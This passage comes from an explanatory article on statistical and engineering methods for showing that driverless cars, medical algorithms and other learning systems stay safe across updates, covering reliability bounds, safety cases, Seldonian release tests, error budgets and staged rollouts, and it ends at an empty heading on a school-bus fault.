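The guarantee fails if none of the candidate models is accurate. Suppose the car has eliminated all but the 4 m/s² model and then drives onto ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². It starts braking 12.5 m from an obstacle, and the first measurement correctly refutes the remaining model, but too late to prevent a crash.

The algorithm permits an action if every remaining model permits it, so when no models remain, it permits every action, including full acceleration. Fulton and Platzer's theorem excludes this case by assuming an accurate model, and their algorithm has no fallback for it. A developer has to add a rule that an empty list of models triggers the fallback controller. That controller must not depend on any of the deleted models, which in practice may mean the car slows down long before it needs to.

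A wrong model can also stay on the list because no measurement has tested it yet. Deleted models don't return, so one that was deleted for being wrong on a dry road is unavailable in rain, even if it would be right there. In another experiment, Fulton and Platzer restored the full list when the car finished crossing a junction and began its next task, avoiding a pedestrian. A developer could do the same whenever the weather changes, but the car would then have to drive cautiously until new measurements shortened the list again.

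### Refuting a claimed failure rate

Many claims are about how often something goes wrong, and a single failure may not refute them. Suppose each trial, such as a trip, fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
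- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trips without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The same rule, which sets the limit at 3/n for n trials without a failure, gives 3/21, or 14%, for the 21 flights of the X-62A, close to the exact 13%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

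The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same and that the trials resemble future use, so three thousand summer trips don't support a claim about winter.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this calculation to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, a developer needs

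3.0 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Strigini (2021) points out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The blog Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and put the figure at 291 million miles.

Claims about more frequent events can be tested with far fewer miles. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the same year, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. But a system that matches the injury rate of human drivers can still have a higher death rate.

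In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) use New York's 13,437 medallion taxis as a benchmark. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet matches that rate would take about 400 million miles of testing. A fleet of the same size could drive that far in five months, but it would be carrying the public before the evidence existed.

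### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour, which is an even stricter target. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion test hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 systems running day and night.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. They showed that too much testing is still needed with growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Others had proposed running separately written programs side by side. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and do so independently, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But to check by testing that the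 failures are independent, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes the same billions of hours.

Western aviation regulators therefore check that the developer followed demanding engineering practices, rather than asking for a statistical demonstration that the software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good engineering and independent evidence, including statistical tests, although the systems it regulates usually have less extreme targets.

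Evidence gathered before the test can reduce the number of miles the car must drive. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that 69 million fatality-free miles could be enough, instead of the 275 million, if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target. Few developers could justify that much confidence in a new car.

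The chance that a safety proof is wrong can also add more risk than the proof allows. Strigini (2025) considers a system with a "proved" mishap probability of 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong, and the real probability in that case is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the proved figure. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that careful assessments before operation can be badly wrong.

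### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. After an update, the developer can discard the old record, keep it or carry part of it over.

Discarding data from earlier versions is the cautious choice. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires tests on the same software version. It considers reusing data across versions of a machine-learning component probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed inside the model. But if a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates and discards its earlier data each time, it can never show a death rate below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

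Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the standard may be too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability, but this is rare, so the record from before the change is still relevant, though less so.

**Keeping all of it** assumes that the update did no harm, even if the developer has good reason to think the model improved. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor with its own lidar applied the brakes when it detected a hazard. They compared two versions of the network in dense traffic:

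| | Earlier version | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The network became safer when driving without the monitor, but the complete car crashed 18% more. Training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could catch and left more of those it couldn't. A developer who assumed that the monitor would still prevent 75% of the crashes would have predicted a drop to about 0.13 crashes per km. The simulated car was far worse than any real one, so the experiment shows only that this can happen, not how often. The Simplex proof isn't affected, because it requires a guard that always intervenes in time, and this monitor often didn't.

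**Carrying part of it over** requires a number for the developer's confidence that the update did no harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this confidence φ. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports and then takes the worst result compatible with them. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most p is at least

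φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where n is the number of failure-free trials of the new version and ε is a stricter failure rate that the engineers aimed for and have some prior confidence of having met. Before any new trials, n is 0 and the formula reduces to φ. However long the old record is, it can't guarantee more confidence in the new version than the developer has in the update itself.

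For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 trips and an engineering target of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

| Confidence that the update did no harm | New failure-free trips needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1,730 |
| 90% | About 830 |
| 95% | None |

Starting again under the 3/n rule would take about 3,000 trips, although the two kinds of confidence aren't strictly the same. The last row shows how much depends on φ. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. If 2 of a developer's last 40 updates reduced reliability, φ seems to be 95%, but with so few updates the true share of harmful ones could be as high as 15%. A certified parameter region can support a high φ for the original task, but a better average score isn't enough by itself.

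The exact wording of the belief matters too. In earlier work, the assumption was only that systems like the new one are usually no worse than systems like the old one. In one example, after about 500 million failure-free trials of the old version, further successes reduced confidence in the new one, because an exceptionally good old version is hard to match. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this by requiring φ to hold whatever the old version's true failure rate is. Adding an independent safety monitor can justify that assumption, but retraining a network to improve its performance usually can't.

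Old evidence may be worth little once operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

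### Bootstrapping confidence

Developers can claim safety for a short period, such as "no accident in the next six months", and renew the claim as evidence accumulates, rather than having to prove safety for the system's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this to airliners. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide 1,000. Those tests can't support a claim about millions of flights, but together with good engineering they may support one about the first few aircraft for six months. If that period passes without an accident, it supports a claim about the next period with a larger fleet.

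Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper works out how far each step can go. Let P be the confidence, before operation, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose it has now operated without one for some time, and the developer wants to continue for k times as long. The chance of no accident is at least the smallest value of

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far without an accident. Since nobody knows x, the method uses the worst value. For P = 82% and k = 1 this is about 48%, a fault that could easily have stayed hidden so far but may well appear soon. The result is 95%.

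| Confidence beforehand | Further operation with 95% confidence of no accident | The same in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the past | 0.1 times |
| 82% | 1 time | 0.4 times |
| 92% | 5 times | 1.45 times |

The last column is shorter because a growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster. The method can help a developer size a release stage, but its results depend heavily on the values in the first column. Bishop and colleagues consider it suitable for simple systems in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, and for the early operation of ordinary driverless cars.

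One accident caused by the system refutes the hypothesis that it has no dangerous fault and sharply lowers the calculated confidence. An update also interrupts the process, because the method assumes a constant failure rate. The developer can continue counting from the old total only if there is a convincing argument that the new version is no less safe. Bishop and colleagues note that there are ways to allow for doubt about that argument, but they have not yet combined them with bootstrapping.

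In *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture on bootstrapping, Koopman objects that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to releasing updates in phases. His objection is well supported when the evidence is mainly miles driven, because a car ten times as deadly as the average human driver has a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death. A first phase without a death therefore hardly distinguishes that car from a safe one. If the initial confidence was misplaced, the people on the road during that phase bear the risk.

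Bishop and colleagues' method needs substantial confidence before the first trip, so they don't claim that miles driven are enough. Koopman disagrees with them about what should justify each expansion, and proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing. A developer would then look for errors in the safety argument during each phase, many of which can show up long before anyone dies.

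### Safety cases and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones. For example, the claim that a car doesn't hit pedestrians may depend on claims about detection, braking, maintenance and how the guard behaves.

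The standard also calls for safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the system or the argument. A camera's 1% miss rate isn't an indicator by itself, because it may be harmless with good radar and unacceptable without it. Ride smoothness is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

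| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The car can always brake at 4 m/s² or more in its operating domain | Deceleration whenever the car brakes fully | One confirmed reading below 4 m/s² |
| The guard prevents at least 99% of the crashes that the current model would cause | Replays of 100 such crashes in simulation | Four or more crashes that the guard fails to prevent |
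| The fleet has at most one serious incident per 100 million km | Incidents across all cars | Two incidents in the first 10 million km |

The braking claim allows no exceptions, so one contrary reading is enough to refute it. The incident claim allows some, and Koopman and Kane warn that a single incident may be the one the claim allows. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one incident in the first 10 million km is 9.5%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.5%. Data from one car can't reveal this kind of violation, so the developer has to combine data from the whole fleet. Checking the total every week also makes a false alarm more likely, so such indicators need statistical tests designed to run continuously.

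The indicator for the guard would have exposed the problem in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, but only if the developer had measured it again for the new network. An update can make the evidence for a claim obsolete even if the claim's wording stays the same. The developer therefore needs to record in the safety case which version each measurement came from, and decide which indicators to reset after an update.

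Indicators can also measure people's work, for example by counting maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. Koopman and Kane use indicators mainly because the safety case may have missed something. Narrow indicators can't reveal a hazard that nobody considered, but a broad one, such as collisions of any kind, can show that the argument is wrong before anyone knows why.

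## Testing each update before it is released

Once a developer has stated what would refute a safety claim, they can try to refute it for each new version before anyone relies on it. Standard statistical methods can work well for a single update. Testing gets much harder when it is repeated every month for years, because small losses and occasional mistakes add up.

### The release test

A sound test of one update goes like this:

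1. The developer fixes the constraint and the highest acceptable chance of a false pass, in which a version that breaks the constraint passes the test.
2. It splits the available cases at random into two parts and locks one away. All the records of one patient go into the same part.
3. It trains as many versions as it likes on the other part and chooses one candidate.
4. It tests that candidate once on the locked-away cases.
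5. If the results show with enough confidence that the candidate meets the constraint, the candidate can go forward for release. If not, the old version stays in use.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built this kind of test into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The designer has to produce an algorithm a that satisfies

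Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the model the algorithm produces from them, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. There can be several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The user has to be able to score bad behaviour in a record, but doesn't need to know which parameters cause it.

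The probability comes from randomness in the data. If 100 teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with δ = 5%, on average at most five would get an unacceptable model. The share of released models that are unacceptable can be higher than 5%, because it also depends on how many bad candidates the training process produces. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates, of which 90 are unacceptable. If each unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of passing and each good one has an 80% chance, then on average 4.5 unacceptable candidates and eight good ones pass. More than a third of the released models would then break the constraint.

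A typical Seldonian algorithm works in two stages. Candidate selection uses the first part of the data to find a model that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test, so it may choose a slightly less accurate model that should pass by a wider margin. The safety test uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

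Ordinary learning algorithms always return a model, however little data they have. When an algorithm instead returns "No Solution Found" for an update, the old version stays in use, which is safe only if it still meets the constraint. The developer should therefore run the old version on the same test cases as the update. If both versions fail, the developer has to narrow the operating domain or switch to a fallback.

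Strict guarantees can need a lot of data. In an invented hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues limited how differently a model could misjudge two groups of applicants. The algorithm needed about 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time when it used a bound that holds for any data within a known range. This fell to about 10,000 with a bound that assumes averages follow a bell curve. They call algorithms that use the second kind of bound "quasi-Seldonian", because the assumption is reasonable but not exactly true. The assumption is least trustworthy for rare, severe harms, because a sample that contains none of them cannot be used to estimate how much they vary.

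### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages their health over time, and too much can lower it so far that they become confused, fall into a coma or die. Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on a simple dose calculator:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

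The correction factor (CF) and carbohydrate ratio (CR) used to calculate an insulin dose have to suit the individual. For a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate, with a blood sugar reading of 158 mg/dL and a target of 108 mg/dL, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give a dose of 10 units, while CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 give about 12 units. The second pair of settings often caused dangerously low blood sugar in the simulated adult used for the main experiment.

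The researchers assumed that a physician had chosen a range for each setting and that the calculator used a random pair from them each day. The algorithm could then switch to one of 27 smaller regions within those ranges. It had to ensure, with δ = 5%, that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, did not become more common. In effect, it judged each region by the days when the random settings fell inside it.

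The researchers didn't need to split the data because there were so few candidates, all fixed in advance. Instead, they divided the 5% error chance by 28, allowing about 0.18% for each candidate and for the original settings.

In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found a better region after only a month of data and always did after about five months. A comparison algorithm always proposed a change, and with little data it often increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalized this. The safety test caused little delay. The comparison algorithm needed about 75 days of data to become 95% reliable, and by then the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was frequently proposing changes.

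The guarantee covered only the constrained outcome, and time with high blood sugar increased. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time. This was correct, because none of the 27 regions could improve the overall score without increasing high blood sugar. Failures also stayed well below 5% in tests on ten simulated adults.

The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments, but the experiment is only a proof of principle. It also tested one change at a time, whereas a learning system may change dozens of times.

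### Gradual decline across approved updates

Suppose a model detects 90% of real episodes, and each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. Twenty updates can all pass correctly and leave a model that detects only 70%. If each update is instead allowed to be up to one point worse than the original model, detection stays at 89% or higher as long as every pass is correct.

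A fixed reference ignores later improvements. If ten updates raise the detection rate to 96%, the eleventh can drop it to 89% and still pass. A developer therefore has to compare each candidate with the versions released since the original, as well as with the original itself.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call the gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last. They scored each model on sensitivity and on specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

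The study compared policies for approving updates in several simulated settings, with 50 runs of each. Sensitivity and specificity ended up almost equal in the settings below, so a single number represents both.

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Every proposal is much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71% | 80% |
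| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit total errors | 78% | 80% | 80% |

In the steady decline, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated between updates. Each update looked like an acceptable trade, but after two updates both scores were 1.25 points lower. Comparing each update with the last approved version allowed the decline to continue for about nine updates. Comparing with the first version stopped it, but worked badly when quality rose and then fell, because the policy kept approving models that were worse than ones already in use.

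Comparing each new version with every approved version avoided both problems. If the tests make no mistakes, a new version can never score more than one margin below the best earlier score. However, the models improved more slowly. When every proposal was much better, the policy with an error limit averaged about 75% over the whole period, compared with 77% for comparison with the last version and 79% for approving everything. Patients would have used weaker models for longer while the evidence accumulated.

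The figures show that a series of individually reasonable approvals can leave a device worse than if nobody had updated it. They don't predict how much a real device would decline, because they come from invented developers and a stable population.

### Error budgets for repeated tests

Decline can also come from chance. If 50 unacceptable updates each have a 5% chance of passing independently, the chance that at least one passes is

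1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

To prevent this, the developer sets an error budget, much like the adaptive shield's safety budget, that limits the chance of at least one false pass across all updates. That chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, whether or not the tests are independent, so the developer can divide the budget among the tests. With a budget of 5% and 50 planned updates, each test can have a 0.1% chance of a false pass.

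If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the chances have to shrink so that even an endless series adds up to the budget. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses shares proportional to 1/k² for the k-th update. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, a budget of δ gives

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²).

Smaller chances of error require more data. Suppose the constraint requires a sensitivity of at least 87% and the new version's true sensitivity is 90%. The table shows roughly how many recorded episodes the developer needs for an 80% chance of passing this good update.

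| Update | Allowed chance of a false pass | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any, without a shared budget | 5% | 720 |
| 1st | 3.0% | 870 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 2,190 |
| 50th | 0.0012% | 3,110 |

The fiftieth test is about 2,500 times as strict as the first but needs only 3.6 times as much data. A developer can manage this increase if records keep accumulating, but not if the number of cases is fixed. With 870 episodes, a good fiftieth update would have only about a 4% chance of passing. Updates that fail also use up the budget, so a developer has good reason to submit only those it expects to pass.

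Feng, Emerson and Simon avoid this gradual halt in approvals by limiting errors within a moving window. One of their policies allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps, and the share of this error budget used by a test becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Another policy also increases the budget when an update proves clearly better than earlier versions. Both keep approving good updates, but neither limits the total number of bad approvals over a device's life, so ten successive windows at 0.2 each could average two bad approvals in total. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

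Updates still need to be compared with a fixed reference, even when the tests have an error budget. *Pay Only for Disagreement* guarantees that, with high probability, no update will pass if it is worse than the version in use by more than the stated tolerance. But the version in use changes with each update, so losses within the tolerance can add up. With a tolerance of one point, twenty updates could each pass correctly and still leave the system twenty points worse than when it started.

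### Reusing the same test cases

The calculations so far assume that the developer tests each update on new cases, which the FDA acknowledges may be impractical, especially when changes are small or frequent. But if the developer reuses test cases, they learn something about those cases from each result, and later versions can end up fitted to them.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, showed that this takes little information. Their simulated developer learned only whether each update had passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted the weight of an irrelevant variable and, whenever an update passed, moved the weight further in the same direction. It tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases, with a 10% chance of error in each test.

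Quality here is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In 75% of runs, at least one worse model passed the test. By the end, the tests showed a gain of at least 0.02, but true quality had fallen by 0.025 on average, because the developer had been fitting its model to the 100 test cases.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" makes a correction possible, because it limits the paths a developer can take. With 15 updates there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tests that could occur, depending on earlier results. Dividing a 10% budget equally among them is safe, but it leaves only 0.0003% for each test, so many good updates are rejected.

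Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover some of the loss by recycling the share of the error budget spent on each approved update. This works because the guarantee limits the chance of making at least one false approval. If an approved update is good, its test made no mistake, so later tests can use its share. If the update is bad, a false approval has already occurred, and recycling can't make the guarantee fail a second time. They recover more by accounting for the fact that successive versions tend to make similar errors.

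In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, the equal split approved an average of two updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. The best method requires the developer to specify in advance how it would normally retrain the model, which fits well with a change plan. It also requires that engineers not see detailed scores or individual errors, which would tell them far more than the correction allows for. An independent body could hold the test set and report only whether each update passed, but engineers would then get no help in finding out why an update failed.

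Simulation can supply fresh cases instead. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies this to AI systems that analyse studies, for example to decide whether two medical products are equivalent. Before each update, the developer freezes the new version and tests it on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer is "no". The developer deploys the version only if the upper bound on its false-positive rate is below a set limit in every simulated scenario. The chance of ever deploying a version whose false-positive rate exceeds the limit stays below a fixed value, however many updates there are and whoever proposes them.

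For such a system, generating the extra data that later updates need takes only computing time. But the guarantee applies only to the simulated conditions. A driving simulator can generate a million new pedestrians, but if it renders wet clothing badly, all of them will have the same fault.

### Test data that no longer match use

Even an unused test set can be out of date if its data come from last year's patients or roads. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over many updates work only if all the data come from one unchanging source. Real populations change, which is often why the model is updated.

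Feng, Emerson and Simon first simulated conditions that made all versions better or worse together. Their error limits still held, because the ranking of the versions stayed the same. They then let the ranking change over time. Each proposed model was worse than the current one on average but better at certain moments, and some proposals passed the test at those moments. The policy with an error limit ended at 63% sensitivity and specificity, while the original model ended at 77%. Averaged over the whole period, the policy scored 69% and the original model 71%.

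The journal version of the study by Feng et al. (2021) recommends that the developer keep measuring all the versions it has proposed, including those it never released, to see whether their scores and ranking stay stable. If the ranking keeps changing, passing the test is weak evidence of how an update will perform next month.

Using only recent cases makes the test more relevant but leaves fewer cases to test on. At 100 episodes a month, the tenth update in the example above needs 22 months of data, and by then the oldest cases may no longer be representative. Pooling cases from similar hospitals shortens the wait.

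### Small groups hidden in an average

As the intensive-care example showed, each small group needs its own pass mark and enough test cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* tests K groups at once and divides the error budget equally among them, so that the chance of any wrong verdict stays within the budget. This matters if the developer wants to release an update for adults but withhold it for children.

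The developer doesn't need to divide the budget if it releases an update only when every group passes. A harmful update would have to pass the test for the group it harms, and that test already limits the chance of a false pass. But a good update also has to pass every test. With ten groups and an 80% chance of passing in each, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time.

In the example above, raising that figure to 80% for the first update takes about 1,700 episodes from each group, instead of 870. If children account for 5% of episodes, a random sample would need about 34,000 episodes to include 1,700 from children, so deliberately collecting more children's cases greatly reduces the total needed.

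Comparing versions can also save experts time. If the old and new versions give the same answer in a case, they are both right or both wrong, so experts have to find the correct answer only where the versions disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* is named after this saving. If the versions disagree on 3% of 34,000 episodes, experts need to review about 1,000. The comparison shows whether the update made things worse for children, but it can't show whether either version is good enough for them, because both may miss the same episodes.

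## Releasing an update in stages

An update that has passed its release test has not yet controlled a machine. Its test cases come from situations that arose with earlier versions, and its own decisions will lead to new ones. Developers therefore often release an update in stages, letting it control more units in a wider range of conditions as the evidence grows. The table gives typical stages for a driverless car. The developer should set all the conditions for each stage before the first one begins.

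| Stage | Entry condition | Exit condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on recorded data | The update has passed its release test | No new failures on past incidents; reviewers can explain every large change in behaviour | Discard the update |
| Shadow running, without control | Replay is complete and the update runs on the car's computer | A set number of hours, with every serious disagreement reviewed | Switch off the new version; the old one is still driving |
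| Supervised use | The override works and trained supervisors are on board | No more necessary takeovers per hour than with the old version | The supervisor takes over |
| A small share of the fleet | The runtime guard works without a supervisor, and engineers have rehearsed the rollback | Enough hours to reveal the rarest event that the stage is supposed to catch | Reinstall the old version on those cars |
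| Wider operating domain | Separate tests cover the new condition, such as snow | Enough encounters with that condition | Remove the condition from the domain |

### What each stage can reveal

In replay, the developer feeds recorded sensor data to the new version and compares its decisions with the old version's. Replay exposes nobody to risk and can cover every incident on record, but the recording shows only how people responded to the old version's actions. If a cyclist pulled out because the car slowed down, the recording doesn't show what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept its speed. Once the two versions' actions differ, the developer needs a simulation.

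In shadow running, the new version receives live data on a working car and calculates what it would do, while the old version drives. The developer can see whether the new version handles current road conditions and whether the car's computer runs it fast enough. But small errors can look harmless. Suppose the new version steers 2 cm too far to the right at every decision. The old version keeps the car in the centre of the lane, so the log shows only separate errors of 2 cm. If the new version were driving, fifty such errors in a row would put the car a metre off course.

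Shadow running reveals more about a system that only gives warnings. A hospital can run a new intensive-care monitor silently and compare its alarms with what happened to the patients, because a silent alarm doesn't affect their treatment. But the hospital can't learn from a silent trial how nurses would respond to the alarms.

Supervised use is the first stage in which the new version's actions have consequences. Reviewers have to judge which of the supervisors' takeovers were necessary, as they do with a monitor's interventions. Supervisors also become less attentive when watching a system that almost never fails.

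Software engineers call a release to a small share of units a canary release. The developer should choose the cars at random and keep the others on the old version, so that a rainy week affects both groups. Suppose the guard overrides the old version once per 100 hours on average, and 20 cars with the new version drive a total of 1,000 hours in five days. At the old rate, the guard would override them ten times on average. If the developer stops the release at 16 or more overrides, there is a 4.9% chance of stopping an update that leaves the rate unchanged and an 84% chance of stopping one that doubles it.

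### Widening the operating domain

Koopman and Wagner proposed phased deployment in 2016, in the paper that used New York's taxis as a benchmark. They thought it impractical to write and check requirements for every road, weather condition and exceptional situation at once. Instead, a developer would first limit where and when the car can drive, for example by type of road, visibility, speed and surrounding traffic, and then relax the limits in steps. Each step adds a limited number of new requirements, which engineers can work out and test before the car drives in the new conditions. The car also has to detect when it has left the permitted conditions and then reach a safe state.

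The 2016 proposal is compatible with Koopman's later objection to justifying each phase by the lack of accidents in the previous one. Under the proposal, the reason to widen the domain is that engineers understand the new requirements, so a million miles without an accident on dry roads would not be a reason to allow snow.

### How large a stage has to be

Suppose a stage is meant to reveal a fault that causes a dangerous event once in 10,000 hours of driving. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, the cars need to drive about 30,000 hours in total, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule. Driving 10 hours a day, 20 cars would take 150 days and 2,000 cars would take a day and a half.

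Both stages contain the same number of hours, so each would produce three events on average if it ran to the end. The larger stage is more dangerous because more cars are driving during the time people need to notice a problem and stop them. In the table, this is assumed to take three days after the first event.

| Cars | Time to reach 30,000 hours | Average number of further events before the cars stop |
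|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 days | 0.06 |
| 200 | 15 days | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 days | 6 |

The large stage would end before anyone had understood its first event. It also exposes far more people at once, and it may not rain during the day and a half the stage lasts. A developer can reduce the risk by starting with 20 cars and adding more only while the results stay good. This catches the most frequent faults while few people are exposed.

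The time this stage takes limits how often a developer can update the system. If the developer updates the car every week, 20 cars drive only 1,400 hours with each version and have a 13% chance of revealing the fault. After a year they have driven 72,800 hours, but no version has completed the stage. A developer that requires 30,000 hours for each version can release about two updates a year with 20 test cars, or 24 a year with 200. Weekly updates would need about 430 test cars.

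Reusing evidence from earlier versions can shorten a stage, as can counting events that are more frequent than crashes, such as guard overrides. However, an update can change how closely these events are related to crashes. Bundling several changes into one release leaves more time for each stage, but the changes can interact and a fault is harder to trace.

### How Waymo decides that a version is ready

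In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe how Waymo approves a new version by predicting its performance from simulation, test results and records from earlier releases, then monitors the cars to check whether they meet the targets on which the approval was based. The researchers acknowledge that it will take years to gain high confidence in results such as injury rates.

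*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses. One compares the predicted collision rate per million miles with a human benchmark at each level of severity. Another tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compares its response with a reference such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Others cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, stops that block traffic, cybersecurity and monitoring in service.

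The staff responsible for each method recommend targets before the evaluation begins and report the results afterwards. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also decides how the release should happen:

- which new conditions, such as denser fog, to include;
- how quickly to install the version in each city;
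- how many miles the fleet may drive;
- how to divide those miles between cities.

The mileage limit helps because total harm depends on both exposure and the failure rate. But the paper gives no numerical targets, no criterion formally takes priority over the others, and the final judgement is qualitative. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked or restricted releases, but outsiders can't tell in advance which results would do so. The process therefore produces claims that the company's own data can refute but that the public can't check.

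Waymo had collected data over 170 million driverless miles by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. These figures combine many software versions, and CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* dates the first public freeway rides to November 2025. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how the current version handles a closed freeway lane.

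### The school-bus fault

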